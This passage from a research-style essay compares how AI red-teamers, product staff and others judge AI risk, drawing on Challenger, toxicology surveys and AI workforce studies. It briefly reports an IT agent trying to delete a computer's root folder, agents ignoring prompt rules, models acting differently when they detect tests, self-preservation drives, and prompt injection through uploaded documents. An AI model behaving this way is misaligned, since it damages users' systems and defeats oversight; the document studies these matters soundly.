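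Lahsen's other objection is that makers and users of climate models are hard to tell apart. Different groups at different sites build parts of the same model, and each group uses parts that others made. Someone who builds the cloud calculations can be only a user of the ocean ones.

Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, gave its own example of modellers trusting models over data. A US government review had found that models predicted faster warming in the tropical atmosphere than at the surface, while measurements suggested the opposite. The reviewers thought measurement errors were the most likely explanation. Isaac Held, a climate modeller, defended them in the comments, arguing that there were good physical grounds for suspecting the long-term data because the models, simple theory and observations of shorter warm spells all agreed. Later corrections to the satellite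 and balloon records removed much of the discrepancy, though many models still overestimate warming in the tropical upper atmosphere. People who blame the data when it contradicts their model are therefore not always mistaken, but it may take years to find out whether they are.

Sundberg (2006), in *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?*, found a similar division at Stockholm University's meteorology department, where she recorded 19 interviews in 2003. Modellers there told her that a single conflicting dataset was enough to refute a model, but in practice they did not discard models for that reason. When model and measurements disagreed, they often faulted the measurements as too few, too detailed or from the wrong places. Scientists who took measurements in the field said that modellers simulated things nobody could check. One said that testing a certain aspect would need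 a million aeroplanes in the air at once.

Hardly anyone in the department did both kinds of work. Several doctoral students wanted to, but each kind took so long to master that they ended up doing only one. This is some evidence against self-selection, because they specialised for lack of time rather than by preference. However, Sundberg did not measure their confidence in the models before and after they specialised, so she can't show that the work changed their minds.

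### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and he asked people around the programme how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, gives answers from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

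For the shuttle's main engines he reports estimates from four sources.

| Source | Relation to the engines | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | Built them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | Oversaw them for NASA | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | Relied on them | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer | Advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The trough fits part of this table, since the managers who depended on the engines were far more confident than the engineers who built them. But the Marshall engineers, who were one step further from production, thought failure about 33 times as likely as the builders at Rocketdyne did. The company's commercial interest could explain that difference, and so could Lahsen's argument that makers sometimes miss what close users notice. Four estimates, some from informal conversations, are too little evidence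 to choose between these explanations.

Feynman also made an estimate from the engines' record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this came to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed.

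Some of the disagreement was about which flight record to use. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because that record included early failures of new designs, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials had Ullian's figures but rejected the comparison, saying that those rockets carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle was bound to be more reliable.

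The shuttle's record was too short to justify their confidence. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the rule of three excludes only loss rates above about 1 in 8. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' figure.

Even people who looked at the same damage drew opposite conclusions. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, through as much as a third of their radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He thought the erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, and that the next flight might erode it further. More flights with partial erosion would not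 have settled the dispute, because each side would have taken them as evidence for its view.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure and did not choose between them. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success so that the money kept coming, which is the incentive explanation. Or, on the exposure explanation, managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers.

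He found no such decline in standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The group had found only about six such errors in the software's history. Management had nevertheless suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive.

### Information that never came together

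The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the exposure explanation in detail in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that, over successive flights, engineers had helped to establish the eroded O-rings as a tolerable risk, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Each decision departed only slightly from the one before, so nobody felt they had abandoned a standard. She rejected the popular account that managers had known the danger and launched anyway.

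Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing things, even if nobody hides anything. Specialists understood their own component and relied on others for the rest. Before each flight, problems went up through several levels of review, with less time and shorter summaries at each level. Senior officials learned that engineers had judged the joint acceptable, but heard little about the engineers' doubts.

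On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the forecast cold. Their managers overruled them after a dispute with NASA managers at Marshall. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Vaughan argues that the Marshall managers were following the rules as they understood them when they did not report it, because they considered the matter settled at their level.

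The engineers' evidence that evening left out the flights without O-ring damage. The discussion concentrated on the flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The people needed to make that comparison were already on the call, and NASA had records of the undamaged flights.

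In the Challenger case, one organisation and its contractor had the relevant facts. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied accidents in which the facts were spread more widely. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he read 84 official British accident reports and found that many disasters had a long incubation period, in which warning signs built up but nobody put them together.

One of his main cases is the collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and 11 people died. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to get across. Railway engineers knew the warning time, the haulage company knew how long and slow its vehicle was, and the police escort knew the route. The crew did not telephone the signalman before crossing, although a notice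 required drivers of large or slow vehicles to do so.

Turner called this a variable disjunction of information, in which several parties deal with the same problem but can't all get the same information about it, and so understand it differently. Disclosure can end an ordinary information asymmetry, but at Hixon no party could have disclosed the danger, because none of them had recognised it. An inspector with full access to the railway's files would have learned the warning time, but not that a transporter was on its way.

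Vaughan and Turner both started from disasters and worked backwards, already knowing which connection people had missed. Organisations that never had an accident probably have plenty of scattered information too. Vaughan and Turner's work therefore shows how separated information can leave honest people with very different ideas of a risk, but not how often this happens.

### Employers and risk judgements

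Surveys, unlike case histories, can measure disagreement among specialists. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the same study, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

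The clearest difference was over whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals can reasonably be expected to cause it in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the question in Canada in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) asked it again in Britain. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| Survey | Toxicologists | Industry | Universities | Government |
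|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least in all three countries. The gap was large in the United States, at 27 to 31 points. The gaps in Canada and Britain were small enough that either one, taken alone, could be due to chance, and only about a third of the toxicologists sent those two questionnaires returned them. In Canada, industry and university toxicologists differed by 16 points, about half the difference between toxicologists as a whole (51.3%) and the public (82.3%).

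The surveys also asked, without mentioning cancer, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Canada the three groups gave almost the same answer, with between 68% and 72% agreeing. In Britain, people in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, by 51.7% to 36.9%. Industry toxicologists were much more sceptical than academics only when the test had found cancer. If their work had taught them that animals are a poor guide to humans, they should have doubted the tests in both questions. Their doubt appeared only when the result was bad for the product, which looks more like an effect of incentives.

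Exposure could still produce this pattern. Among the British toxicologists, 85.5% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. People who test products for a living may have seen many such false alarms, so they could reasonably discount a positive result more than a negative one.

The British survey also recorded respondents' work experience, which is a rough measure of exposure because it doesn't show what each person had actually seen. All the respondents read the same summary of four animal studies of one chemical. Those with more years of experimental work tended to rate the evidence of cancer as stronger, as did those who often worked with animals. The correlations were only 0.19 and 0.16 respectively, so years of experimental work accounted for less than 4% of the variation in these judgements.

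Respondents disagreed even though they all saw the same evidence. Only eight people in Britain and eight in Canada reached the same verdicts as the US government's expert panel on all four animal studies. In Canada, some of the disagreement was related to views that had nothing to do with the chemical. Respondents there who judged the evidence of cancer to be strong were more likely to be women and to consider nuclear power plants a high risk to society, and they distrusted people in authority less.

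Self-selection probably matters too. In the British survey, women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and women made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. Academics were also much more likely than people in industry to rate sunbathing, alcohol and nuclear reactors as moderate or high risks. Chemical companies have little reason to reward toxicologists for worrying less about sunbathing, and testing chemicals teaches them little about reactors. These differences therefore suggest that people with different general attitudes to risk, or different backgrounds, end up with different employers.

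Research on views of nuclear waste found a similar pattern. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than business consultants and those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories. This held across fields, though life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

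The differences between employers were statistically significant, but in a sample of a thousand even small differences can be. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) reported on 1,011 scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, evidently the same group. For scale, about 31% of them thought the temporary storage of nuclear waste carried a lot of risk or extreme risk, compared with 59% of the public and 67% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

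Scientists at federal agencies sided with those at private laboratories, while state and local scientists sided with those at universities. Federal agencies ran the nuclear weapons programme and were responsible for its waste, and a stake in the programme would explain their scientists' views. But staff at federal laboratories were also more likely to have handled nuclear material, so exposure would explain those views too. The difference between fields is just as ambiguous. Life scientists study what radiation does to bodies and engineers study how to contain it, which could shape their views. But people also choose their field, often before they have seen much of either, so their views could have influenced that choice.

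The evidence on worldview is mixed. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of perceived nuclear risk among state legislators but not among scientists. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that scientists' worldviews influence their judgements of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise.

None of these surveys followed people who changed employers, so they can't cleanly separate the explanations. Slovic and colleagues warned that people with different employers also differed in other ways, since academics did more research and people in industry did more product testing. The toxicology results fit incentives and self-selection best, with exposure playing a small part. The nuclear results fit all three explanations about equally well.

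### How far the comparison with AI holds

The certainty trough is hard to apply to an AI company because its staff use what they make. An engineer who writes code with the company's model but had no part in training it is a committed user, and so, according to the trough, would have more confidence in the model than a researcher who trained it. A survey that compares "developers" with "outsiders" would count both as developers and average their answers. Lahsen's objection also applies, since one team trains the model, another builds the filters around it and a third designs the product, and each uses the others' work.

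Critics of missile accuracy could not launch a missile to check it, but anyone can prompt a released AI model, and a security researcher can attack one thousands of times. Critics of AI may therefore have direct evidence for their doubts, which MacKenzie's alienated outsiders mostly lacked. They are likely to know a great deal about how a model can fail but, without logs of total use, little about how often it does.

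Experience with a particular AI model also goes out of date quickly. More than half the Canadian toxicologists had over ten years of experimental experience, and the shuttle kept the same basic design for three decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. A red-teamer's impression of last year's model may be accurate but no longer relevant, and colleagues who joined at different times may be describing different models.

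The research on divided information applies more directly to AI. Monitoring teams, product analysts and external evaluators are as separate as the groups in Turner's accidents. An AI hazard could resemble Hixon if, for example, a developer knew that its agent sometimes ignored instructions, a customer knew that the agent was connected to a payment system, and neither knew what the other knew. An evaluator with full access to the developer would still miss that hazard.

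Incentives may be stronger in AI than in toxicology. Many employees of AI developers hold shares in their company, so their wealth as well as their salary depends on its success. The toxicology surveys suggest looking for the effect of these incentives in how people treat unwelcome results. If product staff accept a safety benchmark when the model passes but question its realism when the model fails, they would be responding much as industry toxicologists did to cancer in animals. Red-teamers could show the opposite bias by questioning only the tests that a model passes.

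Older industries have no close parallel to evaluation awareness, because an O-ring erodes the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The missile tests are the closest comparison, because they also took place in conditions that differed from real use. But missile engineers could list the differences between a flight to the Marshall Islands and one over the Arctic, and estimate how much each would matter. Evaluators of AI models often don't know which details lead a model to classify a situation as a test, or how it would have behaved if it hadn't.

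## What surveys and interviews show about beliefs by employer and role

The toxicology surveys could compare people by employer, but not by what each person had seen in the laboratory. Surveys of people who work on AI have the same weakness. Researchers record where respondents work, and sometimes how often they use AI, but hardly ever which failures they have seen in which models. Interviews come closer to recording this, but they cover far fewer people, and interviewers seldom ask for a probability.

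### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers. Respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were asked to consider only what would be technically possible, whether or not any company used AI that way. Separate questions covered adoption, autonomy, time savings and whether displaced workers would find new jobs, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

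The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but they expected very different things of the next four years.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
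| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Differences in method explain little of the gap between the public's 39% and Anthropic's 91%. Morning Consult, a polling company, recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its staff internally and did not weight their answers. The adults could answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the public figure had risen to 44%.

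Sacher and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by comparing how staff and the public reason from their own jobs to the economy. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relation is almost equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, and probably not in their theories of the labour market.

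Anthropic's staff have unusual experience with AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. They also followed individual employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Employees who have seen this in their own work have a reason to expect more of it.

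But staff and the public agree about present AI and disagree about 2030. If the disagreement arose because staff knew better what models can do, one would expect it to appear first in views of today's models. Staff may instead be extrapolating from the pace of progress after watching several generations of models in quick succession, or they may have applied to Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress. Many also have a financial interest in a future where AI transforms the economy. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic could partly do so by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later.

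Part of the difference in the second and third rows of the table comes from the jobs themselves. American workers include nurses, roofers and bus drivers, and AI can take over less of their work by 2030 than it can of a programmer's, regardless of who makes the forecast. This explanation doesn't apply to the Nobel question, which isn't about the respondent's job.

More importantly, the survey measured expectations about capability and economic effects, not how dangerous people think AI is. A person who expects Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 may be thinking of new medicines, new weapons or both. Unemployment is the only harm in these results. Staff and the public share a pattern of reasoning about it, but staff expect far more automation, so they should be more pessimistic than the public.

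Wilmers and colleagues also report that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents. Even employees at a leading AI developer therefore see a filtered sample of what their own agents do, much as a monitoring team sees a filtered sample of what customers do.

### Daily users worry less

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that the polling company YouGov carried out for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Respondents said how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Of these respondents, 64% were worried about job loss and 56% about cognitive dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves.

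People who used AI at work every day were less worried than people who did not use it about job loss (54% against 70%) and dependency (46% against 62%). This matches what the certainty trough would predict for committed users. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to use AI alongside their own skills, or may show them its limitations.

The second suggestion fits poorly with the August survey, in which the people with the most intensive experience had the highest expectations. The definition of "experience" also matters. People who used AI every day were less worried about jobs, while people who expected AI to take over more of their own work were more pessimistic about unemployment. Heavy users may belong to either group or both.

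Self-selection offers a simpler explanation, and another result supports it. About 6% of respondents used AI daily both at work and in private. They were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, including harms such as terrorism that people don't learn about through everyday chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks the difference in worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

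Although these users were less worried, about 74% of them supported government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. They were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped.

Teachers provide the best hint in the data that exposure matters. In a separate Anthropic study of 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had witnessed cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students. In the national survey, educators were more worried about dependency than any other occupation except arts and design. Teachers' worries differ from daily users' in the direction one would expect, since teachers see how AI affects a whole class of students, while daily users mostly see how it helps them.

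Still, the evidence is only suggestive. Teachers have long worried about calculators and phones, so they may already have had this concern, and a worried teacher will more readily see a weak essay as a sign of atrophy. People's own dependence on AI also seems to have little to do with whether they fear dependence. About a third of those who were not worried said it would significantly disrupt them if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a fifth of those who were worried.

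### What AI researchers say worries them most

Anthropic's staff are not typical of people who work on AI. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Asked an open question about what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Researchers and the public assessed and ranked the risks in similar ways, although the team had expected them to differ markedly. The two groups differed more over the benefits.

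The researchers were fairly optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. It also noted that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results therefore reflect opinions about much weaker systems than those of 2026.

The respondents were also a very broad group, working in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries, according to Ananya Karanam, a member of the team. Most would never have handled an unreleased model from a leading developer. The 3% is an average across people with very different exposure, so a small number of red-teamers could hold quite different views without changing it.

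AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, criticises the UCL survey's method in its *FAQ*. It notes that only 4% of those invited to the UCL survey responded, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It adds that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and reported no attempt to measure whether people who did not respond held different views.

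Only a large distortion would overturn this result, though low response can cause one. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 6%. For it to reach 10%, they would have to be between three and four times less likely to answer, which seems improbable for people with strong opinions about the subject.

Question wording matters more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. This is compatible with the 3%, because the same person could give both answers. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still name misinformation as their main worry because they are certain of it and see it every day. When people rank their worries, they mix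 likelihood, severity and personal salience. To find out whether a red-teamer and a product analyst hold different risk beliefs, researchers have to ask them for probabilities.

### Safety researchers against everyone else

Field's own survey did separate people by the kind of work they do. He emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for six of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

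| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
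| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Both groups are very small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. Even so, the groups differ by two points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. That is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference on self-preservation drives could easily be due to chance.

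Academics and people in industry gave almost the same answers, and none of the differences between them on the nine statements is large enough to rule out chance. In toxicology, people in industry had differed from both academics and government scientists. Here, people who work on safety differ from the others, and employer seems to matter little. Industry respondents were the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time, the opposite of what we would expect if commercial incentives drove the answers. With 14 people, that may be chance, and "industry" respondents could work at a bank or at a leading AI developer.

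Safety researchers were also the most likely to believe that existing methods could lead to AGI. Like Anthropic's staff, they expect more from the technology than others do, and the safety researchers also worry more about it. People may therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how capable the systems will become.

Field asked respondents how well they knew ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, including staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that better communication of the basic concepts would help.

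It is just as plausible that people worry first and then read about what worries them. Familiarity with a concept is also different from exposure to a model's behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, someone can know the arguments about instrumental convergence without ever having seen a model resist an instruction. Field found that safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning techniques, so they were unlikely to have had the most hands-on experience.

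Self-selection is hard to dismiss in this sample. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, where Field was himself a fellow. Respondents who thought the risks were overstated also tended to believe that AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can simply switch them off, while others believed the opposite on all three. Field describes these as two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. This pattern seems more consistent with a general outlook on AI than with separate conclusions drawn from separate observations.

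A larger survey by the Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did find a difference by employer. Pew surveyed about a thousand AI experts in the United States, and those at universities were clearly less confident than those at private companies that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The experts at private companies were in effect judging their own employers and competitors. They may know more about how carefully those firms work, or they may prefer to think well of them.

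### How a product role filters risks

Surveys record differences in opinion but don't show how a job might produce them. The most detailed evidence on that comes from *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM. Each came from a different product team and was building an AI agent for users outside the team, most often for customer support or information technology.

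Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles most concerning for their product from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and reliability. In the interview, they recalled recent team discussions about those kinds of risk. They then ranked five risks that the researchers had drawn at random from those the developer had called relevant. Finally, they diagrammed one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

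The developers noticed risks that interfered with the agent's job. Nineteen of the 35 discussed inaccuracy, often because an agent that works through many steps can build on its own mistakes. One developer insisted on a success rate of at least 80%, arguing that an agent below that level was actively harming the system it was meant to help. Ten discussed the risk that an agent would misuse or damage the tools and data it was connected to. Eight were concerned that agents broke the rules in their prompts, and eight were concerned that the same request could produce different actions on different days.

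Developers learned about some of these failures from direct experience and about others from colleagues. In one case, the cybersecurity team noticed an IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, the top-level directory that contains everything else on a computer. Lee and colleagues found that developers' awareness depended on their own judgement, their earlier experience with simpler AI systems and whatever knowledge was available around them. Developers paid much less attention to job displacement, which doesn't produce an error message, and to the privacy of end users.

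Developers ranked the risks they noticed by what Lee and colleagues call an implicit model of business success. They ranked a risk higher if it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, the safety of live systems or the needs of a client. They also considered how hard the risk would be to fix. This way of ranking is close to the broader of the two definitions of risk that Ziosi and colleagues contrasted, so a developer who calls a risk "low" may mean only that it won't delay the product.

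The third step was deciding what to do, and at this point developers stopped handling some risks altogether. They hesitated over measures that would make the product less useful, conflict with the schedule or fall outside what they saw as their responsibility. Someone else may handle a risk outside a developer's responsibility, but only if somebody tells them about it. Developers also lacked reliable ways to measure whether their controls worked, so a manager who asked about a risk would probably learn which controls the team had added, but not how much those controls had reduced the failure rate. Vaughan found a similar loss of detail as problems moved up through NASA's reviews.

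Many of the controls limited what the agent could do, for example by restricting its access or requiring a person to approve its actions. Such controls can also change what the team later observes. Once an agent can no longer delete files, its record contains no deletions, and a developer who joins afterwards may conclude that the agent is harmless when it has only been prevented from deleting files.

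These findings make a mechanism credible, but the study can't show how strong it is. Lee and colleagues interviewed only developers who had already worked on reducing such risks, so they had no comparison group. Asking participants to recall a product discussion would also bring up product risks, so a developer who didn't mention unemployment may still worry about it a good deal outside work. Three IBM employees analysed the transcripts, though colleagues from outside the company helped develop the categories. Participants may have been reluctant to tell their employer's researchers that a product was dangerous. The 19 people who mentioned inaccuracy did not say how likely it was, so the interviews show what developers pay attention to more than what they believe.

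### What red-teamers look for

Nobody has given the same ranking exercise to the red-teamers of those products, but Microsoft's red team has described its own work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, and to consider possible harms before choosing an attack. It gives the example of the same language model being used for creative writing, where invented details are wanted, and for summarising patients' records, where they are dangerous.

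That advice addresses a weakness of the role. A red-teamer can get an alarming output from almost any model, but the output alone doesn't show who would be hurt. The Microsoft team also warns against confusing red teaming with safety benchmarking, which compares models on a fixed set of questions. A red team searches for failures nobody has listed yet, and the number it finds doesn't measure how safe the product is.

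Microsoft's red-teamers don't only attack models. They also play ordinary users who aren't trying to break anything, and in one exercise they examined how a chatbot responds to a person in distress. This kind of testing reveals failures that an attack would not. The job title "red-teamer" is therefore a poor guide to what model behaviour someone has seen, since one may have spent the year on jailbreaks and another on conversations about grief.

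Red-teamers and product developers can examine the same agent and list mostly different problems. For example, the developer of an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills is likely to record wrong answers, slow replies and inconsistent results. A red-teamer would try to make the agent reveal another customer's bill, perhaps by hiding an instruction in an uploaded document. The accounts from IBM and Microsoft make this difference plausible, though neither measured how often it occurs.

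Microsoft's paper describes the company's own methods, and its writers had reason to present red teaming as useful. They did not ask the team's members how dangerous they thought the products were. The paper is good evidence of what red-teamers look for, but it gives no evidence that they are more worried than their colleagues.

### Insiders who broke with their employers

Some insiders have been more worried than the companies they worked for. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI could cause harms ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and that companies have substantial information about these risks but little obligation to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid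 criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail.

The letter is testimony from thirteen people who chose to sign it, so it can't show what the typical employee believes at companies with thousands of employees. Colleagues who thought the risks were under control had no comparable reason to write a letter. The letter also doesn't describe particular tests or incidents, so a reader can't tell how much of the signatories' concern came from things they saw at work.

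Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, was already concerned about AI before he joined and had written publicly about its rapid progress. He told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. His time at the company may have raised his estimate, and he has said that he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. But anyone who surveyed him only in 2024 would attribute to his work a belief that he had partly brought with him.

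The letter is more informative about incentives. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous. Former employees had faced agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign one, risking most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. Where agreements like these exist, staff will sound more confident in public than they are, and the most worried may be the hardest to hear from. The same caution applies to any survey an employer runs itself, including Anthropic's.

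### The missing comparison

None of these surveys and interview studies put the same risk questions to internal red-teamers, product staff and external evaluators. Field's study comes closest, but its seven safety researchers may never have tested a commercial model. The UCL study covers several sectors but relies on a question about participants' greatest worry. Anthropic's study includes every department, so the company could in principle compare its red-teamers with its product staff, but the questions are about capability. The IBM interviews cover only one role. None of the studies treats external evaluators as a separate group.

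Whether the three groups hold different risk beliefs is therefore an open question. None of these studies measured whether red-teamers are more pessimistic than product staff, although the theory and the anecdotes make that a reasonable belief.

If a future survey did find such a difference, selection could account for much of it. Suppose 30% of people entering the field are seriously worried about AI, and that they are five times as likely as the others to take a job in safety testing and half as likely to take one in product development. On their first day, before seeing any model output, 68% of the testers and 18% of the product staff would be worried. That 50-point difference is as wide as most of the gaps that researchers have found between groups of specialists.

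Incentives could add to the difference, since product staff have a reason to sound confident and testers have a reason to sound concerned. External evaluators have incentives in both directions, because a developer that dislikes their conclusions can decline to invite them back, while a reputation for leniency would make their reports worthless. Some of the apparent difference in opinion between the groups might therefore be a difference in what each can say without harming its own interests.

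Sample size is another obstacle. When about half of respondents hold a belief, a survey needs roughly 4/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between them. Detecting a difference of 15 percentage points (d = 0.15) requires about 180 red-teamers and 180 product staff. With 30 in each group, which is closer to what a single company or evaluator could supply, the survey would reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more. A useful comparison would have to cover several companies that let an outsider survey their staff anonymously.

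Surveys would also need more careful questions than most have used. Asked "How worried are you about AI?", a product analyst might answer about unemployment and a red-teamer about bioweapons. A better question would name one model, one harm and one population, for example by asking how likely a particular released model is to give a member of the public dangerous medical advice in a given number of conversations. The survey would then ask what respondents had seen that was relevant to their answer and how long they had been in the job. If the gap between groups widened with time in the job, that would suggest that selection alone doesn't explain it and that the work itself or what employers reward plays a part.

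## What happens when people are shown new evidence

A survey taken at one time can't show whether a job changed anyone's mind. Studies that question the same people before and after they learn something come closer to showing this, because they record each person's starting view. Few such studies concern AI, and most of those gave people arguments or test results to consider, though one had people attack a chatbot themselves.

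### Newcomers to red-teaming and to the arguments

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 current and former students of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. In one online session of 120 to 150 minutes, each participant had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce demeaning stereotypes about people like themselves. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

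Participants filled in psychological scales before and after the task. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, they became more conscious of stigma, and they felt that others valued their group less. Their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

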